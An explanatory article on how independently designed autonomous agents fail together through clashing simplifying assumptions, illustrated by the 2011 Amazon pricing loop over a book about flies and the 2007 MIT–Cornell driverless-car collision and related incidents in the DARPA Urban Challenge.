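# Collisions caused by clashing simplifying assumptions between independently built autonomous agents

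## How sensible rules in separate agents can fail together

An autonomous agent is a system that senses its surroundings and acts on them without a person choosing each action. Examples include driverless cars, trading programs, and newer assistants that use a language model to operate other software. Designers have to build an agent around assumptions about how the other agents it meets will behave, usually without knowing much about them. When another agent behaves differently, two machines that work well separately can collide or drive a price to an absurd level, even though neither has broken down and nobody meant any harm.

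A small case from Amazon's marketplace in 2011 is a good place to begin, because the whole mechanism comes down to two multiplications.

### Two programs and a book about flies

In spring 2011, a researcher in the biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, a classic of developmental biology published in 1992 and by then out of print. Eisen (2011) reports in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that Amazon listed fifteen used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The new copies belonged to profnath and bordeebook, two busy and apparently reputable sellers. The next day both were asking nearly $2.8 million, and by that evening bordeebook's price was $3,536,675.57.

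Eisen kept reloading the page until he worked out the pattern. Once a day, profnath's program set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook's program set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April.

One round, meaning one update by each program, multiplies the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268. A book that starts at $100 costs about $1,080 after ten rounds, which is high but not unheard of for an out-of-print textbook. At one round a day, it passes $23 million in round 52, after about seven and a half weeks. Eisen's published prices fit this rule closely. Applying eight rounds to $3,536,675.57 gives a price within $50 of the peak.

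Eisen could only guess why the sellers chose these rules. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to slightly undercut the other sellers, as with $9.98 against $10.00. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him more, since it guaranteed that its price would always be higher than profnath's. His preferred explanation was that bordeebook had no copy and would have to buy one from another seller if an order came in. Some buyers would pay extra for its long record of good reviews, and the 27% markup would cover the purchase and leave a margin.

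If he was right, both rules make commercial sense only if the other seller's price is tied to the market, either to what the book cost or to what buyers will pay. Against a shop that holds its price at $100, profnath's program sets a price of $99.83 and bordeebook's sets one of $127.06, and both stay there. When the two programs respond to each other, neither price is tied to the market. Used copies were listed on the same page at $35.54 the whole time, but neither rule took them into account.

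The growth depends on how the two rules combine. Two copies of profnath's rule would undercut each other so slightly that the price would take about 204 rounds to halve, while two copies of bordeebook's would raise it from $100 to $23 million in 26 rounds. In general, the price climbs without limit when the product of the two sellers' factors is above 1 and falls towards zero when it is below 1. Neither seller could calculate that product from its own factor alone.

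On 19 April profnath's price fell to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. It's unclear who stepped in. The news agency UPI (2011) reported Eisen's view that an Amazon employee had probably corrected the prices by hand, whereas Anderson (2011), in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*, credited profnath. The correction did not solve the problem, since by 23 April Anderson found that the price had risen again, to $237.19. Applying the old factors to $134.97 gives about $217 and then $275, not $237.19, so something else had probably changed too.

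People had weeks to notice this price climb, but later pricing programs run much faster. In a 2016 study described by the news site The Markup, Northeastern University researchers tracked more than 16,000 items on Amazon and found that sellers' programs changed prices tens or even hundreds of times a day. At a hundred rounds a day, the climb from $100 to $23 million would take about twelve and a half hours.

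### Terms, and a plain formal version

Each bookseller relied on a *simplifying assumption*, which is something a designer takes to be true of an agent's surroundings, including other agents, so that the agent can decide quickly. An *assumption clash* is a failure in which one agent's behaviour doesn't fit what another agent's designer assumed, though each design is reasonable by itself.

Engineers also distinguish between an agent's *nominal behaviour*, which is what it does when its normal operating conditions hold, and its *off-nominal behaviour*, which is what it does outside those conditions, such as reversing in a junction after a sensor error. Many agents have a *recovery mode*, a set of fallback rules they switch to when they are stuck or have detected an error. A driverless car that always obeyed every lane rule might wait behind a broken-down lorry indefinitely, so its designers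 let it relax some of the rules after a while.

The bookselling programs operated normally throughout, setting every price exactly as the rule prescribed, and the assumption was false from the first round. With vehicles, trouble is more likely to start when one stops operating normally, because a car in recovery mode does things it otherwise never does, and the designers of other cars have mostly considered its ordinary driving. Something like this happened in 2007, when driverless vehicles from MIT and Cornell collided at low speed in a race. *The MIT–Cornell Collision and Why It Happened* (Fletcher, Teller and colleagues, 2008), written by engineers from both teams, attributes the collision to "confounding assumptions across the two vehicle architectures".

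The idea has a plain formal version. Call the agents A and B. A's designers made A safe for a certain set of behaviours by B; call this set S(A). B's designers did the same for a set of behaviours by A, S(B). Then:

- A is safe as long as what B does lies in S(A).
- B is safe as long as what A does lies in S(B).

Harm becomes possible, though not certain, as soon as either agent behaves outside the set of behaviours the other assumes. A car that reverses unexpectedly into an empty stretch of road, for example, hits nothing. A's designers chose S(A), the set A assumes, without access to B's internal workings, so nothing guarantees that B's real behaviour falls within it.

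For profnath's program, S(A) is the set of price histories that do not rise in response to profnath's own price. The rule bordeebook used falls outside that set, and profnath's rule falls outside the corresponding set for bordeebook, so both conditions failed.

One failure can also cause another. Suppose A does something outside S(B). B gets stuck and switches to its recovery mode, but the recovery manoeuvre lies outside S(A). Neither agent then has any assurance of safety, though only A strayed at first. Because each safety condition depends on the other, proofs about such pairs need extra conditions to avoid circular reasoning.

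Designers can always enlarge the set of behaviours that a car allows for in other cars, but this makes it more cautious. A car that allowed for everything another car could physically do would never enter a junction, since the other car could always swerve. Designers therefore have to leave out some possible behaviours, and they disagree about which ones.

### Faults, attacks and conflicts of goals

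Many failures involving two agents are not assumption clashes. The simplest kind is a fault in one agent. If bordeebook's staff had mistakenly typed 12.7 instead of 1.27 as its pricing factor, its price would have been absurd beside any competitor's. With the real factor, the problem disappears when the program faces a shop with a fixed price. A decent rough test for telling the two kinds of failure apart is to replace the other agent with an ordinary one and see whether the problem persists.

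Safety engineers have long worked with this distinction. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Nancy Leveson, who studies accidents in complex systems at MIT: "Safety is a system property, not a component property". The sociologist Charles Perrow had argued that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and are so tightly linked that a change in one quickly affects the rest, but his account concentrated on parts that fail. In response, *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) adds that accidents can also come from working parts that interact unsafely. The bookselling programs were already about as reliable as software gets, so making them more reliable would not have helped.

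One could object that both programs were simply badly written, and this is partly right. Eisen noted that neither had a "sanity check" on its prices, and a ceiling of, say, $500 in either one would have stopped the climb. People will also disagree about which rules are reasonable by themselves. But the missing ceiling does no damage against an anchored price, so a seller who tested the program against an ordinary shop would have had no reason to add one. A ceiling also works even if nobody foresees this particular loop. Dulac and colleagues, who think Perrow too pessimistic, observe that a shipbuilder can provide lifeboats without predicting every way a ship might sink.

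A deliberate attack requires someone who intends the harm. If bordeebook had cut its price to $5 so that profnath's program would follow, then bought the copy for $4.99, that would have been an attack. Such an attack was plausible, since Eisen and his friends had started to think about ways to profit from prices they could predict to the fifth significant digit. An attacker may well exploit a simplifying assumption, but the remedy then has to work against an opponent who will look for another.

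Conflicts of goals are harder to separate from clashes of assumptions. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a long survey of how groups of AI systems go wrong, defines miscoordination as a failure to cooperate between agents with the same goal, and conflict as a failure to cooperate between agents with different goals. One example of conflict comes from simulations in which language models share a resource such as a lake full of fish. Each agent gains by taking more now, and even with the best models the resource survived in only 54% of cases. By these definitions the booksellers' case also looks like a conflict, because they were rivals for the same buyer and ended up with a result that suited neither.

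The booksellers' price would have climbed just the same if one company had owned both shops and left the two rules in place, so rivalry was not the cause. By contrast, a single owner of all the fishing boats who cared only about the total catch would have had no reason to overfish. In most of the cases that matter for safety, rivalry is even easier to rule out than it was with the booksellers, because the agents' goals are nearly the same. Hammond and colleagues point out that two driverless cars on one road lose far more from a collision than either could gain by risky overtaking. They also note that agents which perform well in isolation can still choose incompatible strategies.

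Failures of this kind are sometimes called emergent. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, uses the word for system behaviour that is hard to predict from the behaviour of the components. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, asks whether such failures are emergent or just unexpected, and leans towards the second, though he thinks it may help to treat them as a separate kind. The pricing of the book about flies supports his view. Anyone who knew both sellers' factors could have predicted the price weeks ahead with a pocket calculator, but each seller had chosen only one factor and apparently never looked for the other. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) warns that language-model agents can cause failures between agents that "no single organisation's controls can reach". The two booksellers were close to that position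 with one line of arithmetic each, although either could have protected itself with a price ceiling.

### Why designers have to simplify

Designers can't simply stop making assumptions about other agents. The 2007 Urban Challenge, a race that the US defence research agency DARPA held on a former air base, is a good example of why. Fletcher and colleagues describe both vehicles' software in unusual detail.

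Sensors are part of the reason. MIT's vehicle, Talos, had a rotating laser scanner, a dozen smaller laser units and fifteen radars, but it still had difficulty telling whether an object was moving. As Talos drove, its sensors picked up different parts of a wall or parked car, which could look like motion. The team therefore set the software to report an object as moving only above 3 metres per second, roughly a jogging pace. This removed many phantom vehicles, but the software made no prediction for anything slower.

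Until June 2007, Talos's software sorted objects into vehicles and non-vehicles. Then, on one test drive, the sensors briefly lost a car at a junction and picked it up again under a new identification number. The software treated the car as a new arrival, and Talos went out of turn. The engineers dropped the vehicle category because they wanted fewer assumptions in the programs that used the sensor data, but the new system relied on different assumptions, about what counts as static and what counts as moving. I doubt that any choice of categories would have let them avoid making assumptions.

 

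Computing time is limited as well. Cornell's vehicle made a new plan ten times a second. To judge a scene properly, its software would have had to estimate how many obstacles there were, which sensor reading belonged to which obstacle and where each one was heading, all at once. The team split the problem in two and used random sampling to match readings to obstacles, which occasionally produced a wrong match. Predicting other drivers' reactions takes even more computation, because what the other car does depends on what this one does. If two cars have five options each and the software looks three moves ahead for both, there are 5⁶ or 15,625 sequences to consider. A third car raises the number to almost two million. Designers have to limit this search, usually by assuming that the other car will carry on as it is or follow the rules of the road.

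Designers also normally cannot see how the other agents were designed. Eleven driverless vehicles shared the course in 2007, which makes 55 possible pairs, and a software change in one vehicle alters ten of them. DARPA gave every team the same map a day before the race, but the map did not show how a competitor's car would behave when its software classified the road as blocked. Eisen worked out both booksellers' rules from a public web page within days, but each rule was a single multiplication that ran every day. A rule for getting out of a blocked junction can be observed only when a junction is blocked.

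Studying one agent more closely does not fill the gap either. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) describes hazards that are absent when agents run alone, including coordination failures in which agents work at cross-purposes. Hammond and colleagues found in 2025 that developers were still building and testing AI systems in isolation, even though those systems would soon interact with one another.

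## The 2007 collision between the MIT and Cornell vehicles

Early in the afternoon of 3 November 2007, MIT's driverless Land Rover, Talos, and Cornell's driverless Chevrolet Tahoe, Skynet, bumped sides at walking pace as both turned into the same lane. Neither suffered more than scrapes, and both finished the race. The collision is worth studying closely because each car logged what its sensors detected and what its software planned, and engineers from both teams analysed the logs together. Fletcher and colleagues list failings on both sides in detail, even though the two teams may have had some reason to prefer an explanation that blamed nobody. MIT also published Talos's race logs for anyone to check.

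### The race and the junction

DARPA set up the Urban Challenge to speed up research on driverless vehicles for the armed forces. According to DARPA, 89 teams applied, 35 were invited to eight days of qualifying tests, and 11 reached the final. Each finalist had to drive 60 miles within six hours while obeying California's traffic laws. Officials gave time penalties for dangerous or mistaken driving, so a vehicle could lose time by driving badly as well as by sitting still. Thirty Ford Tauruses with professional drivers added to the traffic. A DARPA chase car followed each driverless vehicle, and the chase car's driver could pause the vehicle by radio or, in extreme cases, kill its engine.

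About four and a half hours into the race, Skynet reached the end of George Boulevard, where it had to turn into a one-way loop named Main Circuit. Its chase car stopped behind it, and Talos stopped behind the chase car. Skynet paused, drove about two car lengths into the junction and stopped. It then backed up, stopped, crept forward a car length and stopped again. Meanwhile, Talos drove past the chase car on the left and pulled up at the stop line. Talos then started around Skynet's left side and looked as if it would get past, but it turned right, close in front of Skynet, just as Skynet was moving forward.

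Fletcher and colleagues write that Skynet reversed about three car lengths in their description of the scene, but one vehicle length in their account of its software, and they don't reconcile the two. Skynet had advanced only about two lengths, so reversing one would have left it well out in the junction, and reversing three would have put it behind its starting point, close to its own chase car. Fletcher and colleagues also write that it returned almost to the stop line, which fits a distance of about two lengths better than one or three. The explanation of the crash does not depend on which distance is right.

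### Why Skynet stopped and reversed

Skynet stopped because its software represented the turn as much tighter than it was. DARPA's map described each road as a string of GPS points. Cornell's software joined these points with straight lines and widened the lines into a polygon, which it treated as the lane. The polygon matches the real lane well on straight or gently curving roads, but on a sharp bend its straight edges can cut off much of the road. The turn into Main Circuit was sharp, and concrete barriers and a spectator area closed it in on the right. The barriers took up a large part of the polygon, leaving Skynet only a narrow strip to drive in, even though the road itself was much more open.

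Ten times a second, Skynet's path planner took a rough route through the available space and smoothed it. It placed *n* equally spaced points along the route and slid each one sideways by a distance *w*ᵢ. It then chose these distances, along with a speed *v*ᵢ at each point, to make the following cost as small as possible:

J = α_c Σ cᵢ² + α_d Σ (cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ)² + α_w Σ (wᵢ − wᵢᵗ)² + α_q Σ (qᵢˡ + qᵢʳ) + α_a Σ aᵢ² − α_v Σ vᵢ

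Here *c* is the curvature of the path, *w*ᵗ is the preferred sideways position, *q*ˡ and *q*ʳ measure how far the path intrudes on the desired spacing to the left and right, and *a* is forward acceleration. The α terms are weights the engineers tuned. A smooth, fast path with plenty of clearance has a low cost, and the planner could trade one of these qualities for another, such as a little clearance for more speed.

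The planner also had six conditions that every path had to meet. For instance, a path had to stay inside the lane polygon and keep a fixed minimum distance from every obstacle. If no path met all six, Skynet braked. This happens easily in a narrow strip. If the strip were 10 centimetres wider than Skynet needed, estimating one barrier's position 15 centimetres too far into the strip would rule out every path.

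Skynet's estimates shifted slightly from one planning cycle to the next because the software regrouped its laser readings each time and used random sampling to match them to obstacles. The corner made this worse because the narrow polygon forced the car to drive close to the barriers, and Skynet's lasers and radars tended to produce more false detections within 1.5 metres of an obstacle. Most of these errors cleared after one or two cycles, so Skynet only tapped its brakes. It stuttered like this several times at the same corner during the race.

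Before the collision, however, the error lasted longer. The software assigned some readings to the wrong obstacle, which created a phantom object partway into the lane, and Skynet braked hard. The software deleted the phantom after about two seconds. By then the planner had kept the altered constraints long enough to declare the lane blocked, and Skynet switched to a mode that Cornell's team called blockage recovery. It entered this mode ten times in the six hours of the race.

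Cornell's engineers needed something of the kind, since a car that waits behind a phantom obstacle may never finish. They designed blockage recovery as a series of steps that took several minutes to run through:

1. Check the blockage over several planning cycles, in case it is a brief sensor error.
2. Reverse, or look for another route on the map.
3. If there is no other route, clear the stored map of obstacles, to get rid of old mistakes.
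4. If that fails, widen the permitted lane, then ignore obstacles, starting with the smallest.

At Main Circuit, Skynet went through the steps in a slightly different order. It first reversed to line up better for the turn. It then reconsidered the turn while ignoring small obstacles, found a path and moved forward. There were no more phantoms, but small errors in the laser readings made the path seem blocked again. The software moved up to the highest level of recovery and allowed Skynet to drive outside the lane boundaries, but the barriers still appeared to block the way.

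Another reversal might have helped, but Cornell's engineers had ruled out a second one at this level so that Skynet couldn't go back and forth for ever. Instead, the software started a timer. If the error didn't correct itself within several minutes, Skynet would clear its obstacle map and eventually restart its planner. Meanwhile, Skynet stayed stopped in an open junction because of a blockage that did not exist.

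### Why Talos drove round it

Talos should have queued behind the chase car, but a bug in its map of drivable space had made the lane about 3 metres too wide on the left, which gave it room to squeeze past. Talos was in its normal driving mode and had not relaxed any of its rules.

Talos then drove so close to Skynet because its software had no category for vehicles and sorted everything into static and moving obstacles. MIT's engineers had first tried labelling anything about the size of a car as a car, but on cluttered streets this simpler method found cars everywhere. The mistake in June 2007, when Talos briefly lost track of a car at a junction and then took that car's turn, showed that other programs in Talos relied on the label "vehicle" being correct and on each vehicle keeping the same identification number. The engineers could have made labelling and tracking errors rarer, but they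 did not expect to eliminate them.

The alternatives in 2007 were not very good either. In *A Perception-Driven Autonomous Urban Vehicle*, the MIT team's description of Talos, Leonard, How and colleagues report that the team evaluated a commercial Mobileye camera system. It tracked cars well from the front and rear on highways, but it could not cope with the tight bends, unusual angles and clutter of the Urban Challenge. In the manuscript of the joint paper, Fletcher and colleagues explain that detecting whether something was moving was much easier than detecting whether it was a car.

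MIT's vehicle, Talos, could tell moving objects from stationary ones more easily only when they were moving fast. Its software grouped laser readings into chunks up to 35 centimetres across and joined chunks within 25 centimetres of each other into objects. Fifteen times a second, it compared each object's outline with the previous one to estimate the object's speed. But a parked car's outline could also shift as Talos drove past it. At fifteen comparisons a second, a shift of 10 centimetres between comparisons looks like a speed of 1.5 metres per second, and a shift of 20 centimetres looks like 3.

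The software averaged these estimates, which removed some of the noise. Measuring low speeds accurately would have required following each object for longer, but the team wanted to detect fast objects, the most dangerous ones, with as little delay as possible. Leonard and colleagues found that the system reliably tracked objects moving faster than 3 metres per second, and the team set its threshold there. Talos's fifteen radars could measure speed directly, but their readings could be wrong by a few metres per second, more than the speed of a slow car. The radars also could not easily distinguish a car from a bolt lying on the road, so the team used them only for moving objects.

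This classification determined how much space the software kept clear around an object. If an object counted as moving, the software marked a no-go area ahead of it, which grew with the object's speed. In a lane, the area followed the lane. In a junction, it extended towards the exit for which the object seemed to be heading. A static object normally got a fixed margin of 30 centimetres, and the software did not predict its movement. Skynet moved off at about 1.5 metres per second, half the threshold for counting as moving. At that speed, a car covers 30 centimetres in a fifth of a second.

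MIT's team had a fallback for slow objects that Talos classed as static. Talos made a new plan ten times a second, and its planner penalised paths that ran close to any obstacle, so the car could adjust its path if such an object crept forward. This works well where there is space to spare, but it protects a car much less once the car has entered a gap between a slow object and the edge of its lane.

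Talos also had rules that might have kept it out of the gap, but none of them applied to Skynet, which was inside the junction. On an ordinary stretch of road, the software marked restricted areas in front of and behind an obstacle in the lane. Talos could enter such an area only if it could stop somewhere beyond it, so it would queue behind a car that blocked the road. The software did not mark these areas inside junctions, because the engineers expected obstacles there to be signposts, traffic islands and encroaching trees, and Talos might well have queued behind a signpost.

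The rules for taking turns didn't apply either. By Leonard and colleagues' description, Talos gave way to:

- a large object waiting at another entrance to the junction;
- a moving object in the junction that would not leave it within one second;
- traffic on a crossing road that would arrive within nine seconds.

Skynet had already passed through the same entrance as Talos, and it was either stationary or too slow to count as moving. Under these rules, Talos had no vehicle to wait for.

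Skynet's manoeuvres held Talos up once. While Talos was still beside the chase car, Skynet reversed onto the point at the stop line that Talos was trying to reach, and Talos halted. When Skynet moved forward, Talos drove up to the line, checked for traffic and moved its target to the exit of the junction, then further along Main Circuit. To enter the exit lane at a shallow angle, it had to pass Skynet on the left and then pull to the right. Talos penalised this route heavily because it ran close to Skynet, but none of its rules prohibited it. If Skynet had stayed where it was, Talos would have got through, as it had got past concrete barriers all day.

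### The last second

Just as Talos pulled out to pass, another small change in Skynet's laser readings let Skynet find a path, and it drove forward.

Two parts of Skynet's software could have taken Talos into account. The part that chose manoeuvres by monitoring nearby vehicles disregarded Talos because Talos was outside the lane polygon. The path planner disregarded Talos because Talos did not yet obstruct the path ahead. Fletcher and colleagues don't give Cornell's reason for filtering vehicles by lane, but it makes sense in ordinary traffic, where a car outside one's own lane is usually driving in another lane. A vehicle that reacted to every such car would hardly move.

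The recovery mode undermined this reasoning. It had just allowed Skynet to drive outside the lane polygon, but the software still used the polygon to select which other vehicles to consider, so it ignored traffic outside the lane.

Skynet's sensors did not make up for this. The lasers on its sides scanned in a vertical plane. They could detect something right beside the car, but they gave only a rough position and no speed. Once Talos was alongside, Skynet's software no longer tracked it as a moving object, and it began to do so again only when Talos came into view of the lasers on the front bumper. The two logs, aligned at the moment of contact, give this sequence:

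| Time from contact | What happened |
|---|---|
| About −1,000 ms | Skynet starts tracking Talos as a moving object |
| −550 ms | Talos's planner runs out of safe paths and triggers an emergency stop |
| About −500 ms | Talos is too close for Skynet to sense properly; Skynet's software extends its last known speed and heading |
| −400 ms | Talos is coasting; DARPA pauses it |
| 0 | The cars touch, with Talos moving at 1.5 m/s |
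| +750 ms | Talos comes to rest |

Skynet tracked Talos for only about half a second, or five planning cycles, and did not change its speed or heading in that time. It lost track of Talos at almost the same moment that Talos began its emergency stop. From then on, Skynet's software represented Talos as driving at a steady speed when it was slowing down.

Fletcher and colleagues write that Skynet had no evasive manoeuvre available, with barriers on its right and Talos on its left. This is convincing for steering but less so for braking, since a car travelling at 1.5 metres per second can stop within about 30 centimetres under moderate braking. But apparently nothing triggered braking in Skynet's planner, and Talos might have hit Skynet even if it had stopped.

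Talos had a safeguard against being left without a way to stop. Its planner simulated many possible paths from randomly chosen points and joined them into a branching tree. Every branch had to end with the car at a standstill, and Talos started along a path only if the stopping place was safe. The safeguard depended on the accuracy of the planner's picture of the surroundings. When Skynet moved forward, the gap between it and the left edge of the lane narrowed, and no branch in the tree was safe any longer.

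MIT's engineers had written an emergency plan for this situation, which was to brake as hard as permitted and keep steering along the last path that had worked. The joint paper gives no reason for keeping the steering, though presumably it seemed safer to follow a path the planner had recently checked than to swerve onto an unchecked one. The last workable path turned right, across the front of Skynet. The planner also continued to treat the edge of the lane as a hard limit, so it could not plan a path out of the lane to avoid the other car.

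Talos had little time to brake. It was travelling at around 2 metres per second shortly before the impact and at 1.5 when it hit Skynet. If it was still travelling at 2 metres per second when its planner triggered the stop, it decelerated at an average of only 0.9 metres per second squared and covered almost a metre before contact. The impact pushed Talos about 30 centimetres forward and to the left.

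DARPA's pause came 150 milliseconds after the emergency stop by Talos's planner. People generally need at least 200 milliseconds to react to something they see, so whoever sent the pause had probably recognised the danger before the planner triggered the stop.

### The assumptions in pairs

Each car's software relied on assumptions that the other car's behaviour contradicted:

| Car | Assumption built into its software | What the other car did |
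|---|---|---|
| Talos | An object slower than 3.0 m/s will stay where it is | Skynet set off from a standstill at about 1.5 m/s |
| Talos | An obstacle inside a junction is a signpost, traffic island or tree | Skynet stopped in the junction, reversed and stopped again |
| Talos | A vehicle that should go first is at another entrance, approaching, or clearly moving | Skynet had used the same entrance and was standing in the junction |
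| Skynet | A vehicle outside the lane polygon does not affect the turn | Talos overtook outside the polygon and then cut in |
| Skynet | For an object right alongside, it is enough to detect that it is there | Talos was driving past |
| Skynet | A vehicle too close to sense keeps its last speed and heading | Talos was making an emergency stop |

These assumptions work well in ordinary traffic. A parked car in Skynet's place would have stayed still while Talos passed. A human driver in Talos's place would most likely have waited in the queue, and Skynet would have completed its turn alone, though clumsily. The collision was therefore an assumption clash by the rough test of replacing one agent with an ordinary one. The lane-width bug complicates this classification because it was a plain fault in Talos and helped put Talos where Skynet's designers did not expect a car.

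Both cars shared one simplification that made the others more dangerous. Both teams had tuned their vehicles to get inside the lane boundaries quickly, so the two cars converged on the same strip of road at the exit from the junction. The tuning came from the qualifying event, where one test required vehicles to merge into heavy traffic between concrete barriers. A car that was slow to enter its lane there risked meeting oncoming traffic. Main Circuit was one-way and had no oncoming traffic, but neither car's software relaxed the rule.

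MIT's results in that test show how much caution could slow a vehicle. The evening before its first attempt, the team re-examined its merging rules, and the gap that Talos required in traffic rose from 8 seconds to 13. Talos drove safely but completed only 7 laps in 24 minutes, because such gaps rarely appeared. For the second attempt, the team cut the gap to 9 seconds and let Talos prepare its path while it waited. Talos then completed 10 laps in 12 minutes, nearly three times the rate. These results gave the team good reason not to make Talos more hesitant around every slow or stationary object.

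Still, MIT's engineers had evidence that a driverless car might behave as Skynet did, because Talos had its own recovery mode. Leonard and colleagues list its timers. After 10 seconds without progress, Talos could leave the centre of its lane to pass an obstacle, and its safety margin shrank from 30 centimetres to 15. After 15 seconds it could reverse, and after 20 seconds the margin fell to zero. After 80 seconds it moved to a second stage, and if it remained stuck there for another 80, it dropped lane limits and treated the road as an open field with obstacles.

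Both teams had built cars that could back up in the road or cross lane lines when stuck, and neither had written rules for meeting another car that did the same. Leonard and colleagues conclude that the root cause was MIT's failure to anticipate unexpected behaviour from a stopped or slow-moving robot. They also suspect that their algorithms contained implicit assumptions from designing for DARPA's rules. This is plausible because the rules described how vehicles should queue, pass and take turns. A designer who works from them will naturally picture other vehicles doing those things, not reversing out of a clear junction because of a phantom obstacle.

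Fletcher and colleagues observe that human drivers avoid driving directly in front of an occupied car even when it is stationary, since it might set off at any moment. Skynet looked to Talos's software much like the parked cars on the qualifying course. People also look for signs of what another driver is about to do. DARPA's traffic drivers were unnerved because they could not make eye contact with the robots, so they watched the robots' front wheels. Fletcher and colleagues argue that better sensors alone would not have been enough, because even perfect detection gives only a vehicle's current path, and a car that keeps stopping and starting can change that path within a second. They hope that vehicles will one day broadcast their intentions to each other.

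## Other close calls in the 2007 race, and the part played by bugs

The collision between Talos and Skynet was one of seven incidents between robots that day. One of the other six also ended in contact. Fletcher and colleagues compiled the list of incidents from the race webcast and the vehicles' logs.

| Time into the race | Vehicles | What happened | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 h | Skynet, XAV-250, Ben | Skynet overtook a queue and met two oncoming cars | DARPA paused cars |
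| 1 h 30 min | Ben, Knight Rider | Ben began merging into a lane where Knight Rider had just stopped | DARPA paused Ben |
| 2 h | Caroline, Talos | Caroline turned left across Talos's path | Talos made an emergency stop; DARPA paused both |
| 3 h | Caroline, Talos | The cars met head-on in an open area | Collision |
| 4 h | Odin, Talos | Both set off into a junction | Talos braked and swerved |
| 5 h 20 min | Ben, Talos | Talos turned left in front of Ben | Ben stopped |

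Ben was a Toyota Prius entered by the Ben Franklin Racing Team. Knight Rider came from the University of Central Florida, XAV-250 from Intelligent Vehicle Systems and Odin from Virginia Tech. Caroline was a Volkswagen Passat from the Technische Universität Braunschweig in Germany.

### Cars that stopped and set off again

Talos's two later close calls came from how its software measured the danger from an approaching car. It used time to contact, the distance to the other car divided by its speed of approach. A car 20 metres away and approaching at 5 metres per second has a time to contact of 4 seconds. If it has slowed to 1 metre per second by the time it is 10 metres away, the time to contact rises to 10 seconds, just over the 9-second threshold below which Talos gave way. If the car stops, the time to contact becomes infinite and Talos is free to go. But a car that stops 5 metres away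 and then accelerates at a moderate 2 metres per second squared covers those 5 metres in about 2.2 seconds.

About four hours into the race, Talos was waiting at a stop line to drive straight across a junction while Odin approached. Odin stopped as it entered the junction, and Talos set off. Odin also set off, and got moving much faster. Talos braked and planned a new path sharply to the left. Odin and its chase car finished their turn, and Talos continued behind them.

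Eighty minutes later, Talos was waiting to turn left as Ben approached. Ben stopped, Talos began its turn, and Ben then crept into the junction. This time Talos didn't react. Ben was moving too slowly for Talos's software to class it as a moving object, and was too far to the right to obstruct Talos's path. Talos finished the turn and Ben stopped again.

In both cases, Talos's software assumed that a stopped car would stay stopped. That is a poor assumption at a junction, where drivers who have stopped move off as soon as they can.

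Several other teams partly solved this problem with a simple "was moving" flag. Their software attached it to any object it had once tracked in motion, so a car that stopped in a queue still counted as a car. Fletcher and colleagues cite Tartan Racing, whose car Boss won the race, as an example. Talos had tracked both Odin and Ben on their way to the junction, so this flag would have marked both as likely to move again. It would not have helped with a car that was already stopped when it came into view.

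### A head-on meeting in an open area

About three hours into the race, Talos approached Caroline, which was standing still near the exit of a zone, an open area without marked lanes. Talos was heading for the same exit and planned a route between the zone's fence on its left and Caroline on its right. Caroline then crept forward. Talos's software treated Caroline as a static object that kept turning up in a new place, and kept adjusting the path to pass it on the left. Eventually the planner ran out of safe paths and triggered an emergency stop, but the cars still collided.

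Leonard and colleagues write that they don't know why Caroline kept advancing, or why it did not use the free space on the other side of Talos. Rauskolb's *Caroline*, the Braunschweig team's description of its car, partly explains this. The car's software classed the situation as an "obstacle field", a term from DARPA's evaluation criteria, and pulled the car to the right to pass Talos. Talos steered to its own left, so both cars moved into the same strip of ground.

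Keeping right is a *convention*, one of several equally good ways to coordinate, and it works only if everyone follows it. Two cars would have passed safely if both had pulled right or both had pulled left. Caroline's manoeuvre relied on the other car keeping right or at least holding its course. Talos's software searched for a gap beside an object and gave no priority to gaps on the right.

The collision twisted the rod that carried Caroline's laser scanners, and DARPA retired the car. Rauskolb considers it unresolved which car caused the accident, and the detailed logs that might settle the question are missing.

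The same two cars had met an hour earlier without touching. Talos was driving straight on, with a plan that relied on oncoming traffic giving way, when Caroline turned left across its path. This time Caroline was moving fast enough for Talos's software to class it as a moving object and project its path to the nearest exit from the junction. The projected path crossed every path Talos had planned, which triggered an emergency stop just before DARPA paused both cars.

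The two meetings show how abruptly the behaviour of Talos's software changed at the threshold of 3 metres per second. Where the software could not work out a moving object's route, it extended the object's motion in a straight line for three seconds, which at the threshold speed covers 9 metres ahead of the object. For an object just below the threshold, the software kept only its usual margin of 30 centimetres.

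Nobody has explained why Caroline failed to give way. The Braunschweig team's logs didn't show the cause, and Rauskolb suggests a problem with the front sensors or with the software that interpreted the scene. A sensor failure would make this a fault in one car rather than a clash of assumptions. But Talos had paused on entering the junction and had only just moved off when Caroline turned, so Caroline's software may have made the same mistake that Talos's software later made with Odin. This is a guess from the timing alone.

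### Queues and pauses

The two earliest incidents also began with a stationary car. About an hour into the race, Knight Rider stopped at a junction and stayed there. Its chase car and a human-driven traffic car queued behind it, followed by Skynet. DARPA's rules prohibited overtaking close to a junction, but the three cars ahead of Skynet put it outside the prohibited stretch. The rules also required vehicles to switch to a traffic-jam mode after a long delay at a junction. Skynet waited, then pulled out into the oncoming lane. This was safe only if the lane stayed empty until Skynet could get back, but XAV-250 soon turned the corner towards it.

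DARPA paused both cars and let XAV-250 past. Skynet could not get back into its own lane and was too near the junction, so it pulled over to the kerb and waited. Then Ben came round the same corner. DARPA paused Skynet again, and Ben got through after Skynet's chase car moved aside. The driver of Ben's chase car mounted the kerb to keep well away from Skynet, although Ben had just passed without needing to.

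Early in the race, Caroline also came up behind a traffic jam. As Rauskolb describes, it apparently treated the stopped car ahead as a stationary obstacle and tried to pass, then got stuck in the earth banks beside the road until people freed it. Three separately built vehicles had at some point driven round cars that were only waiting, so carelessness by one team is a poor explanation.

In *DARPA Urban Challenge 2007*, an eyewitness report for a defence news site, Oren writes that Skynet froze partway through overtaking. Fletcher and colleagues report that DARPA had paused it. A paused robot looks much like a stuck one to an onlooker, and other robots' sensors presumably could not tell them apart either.

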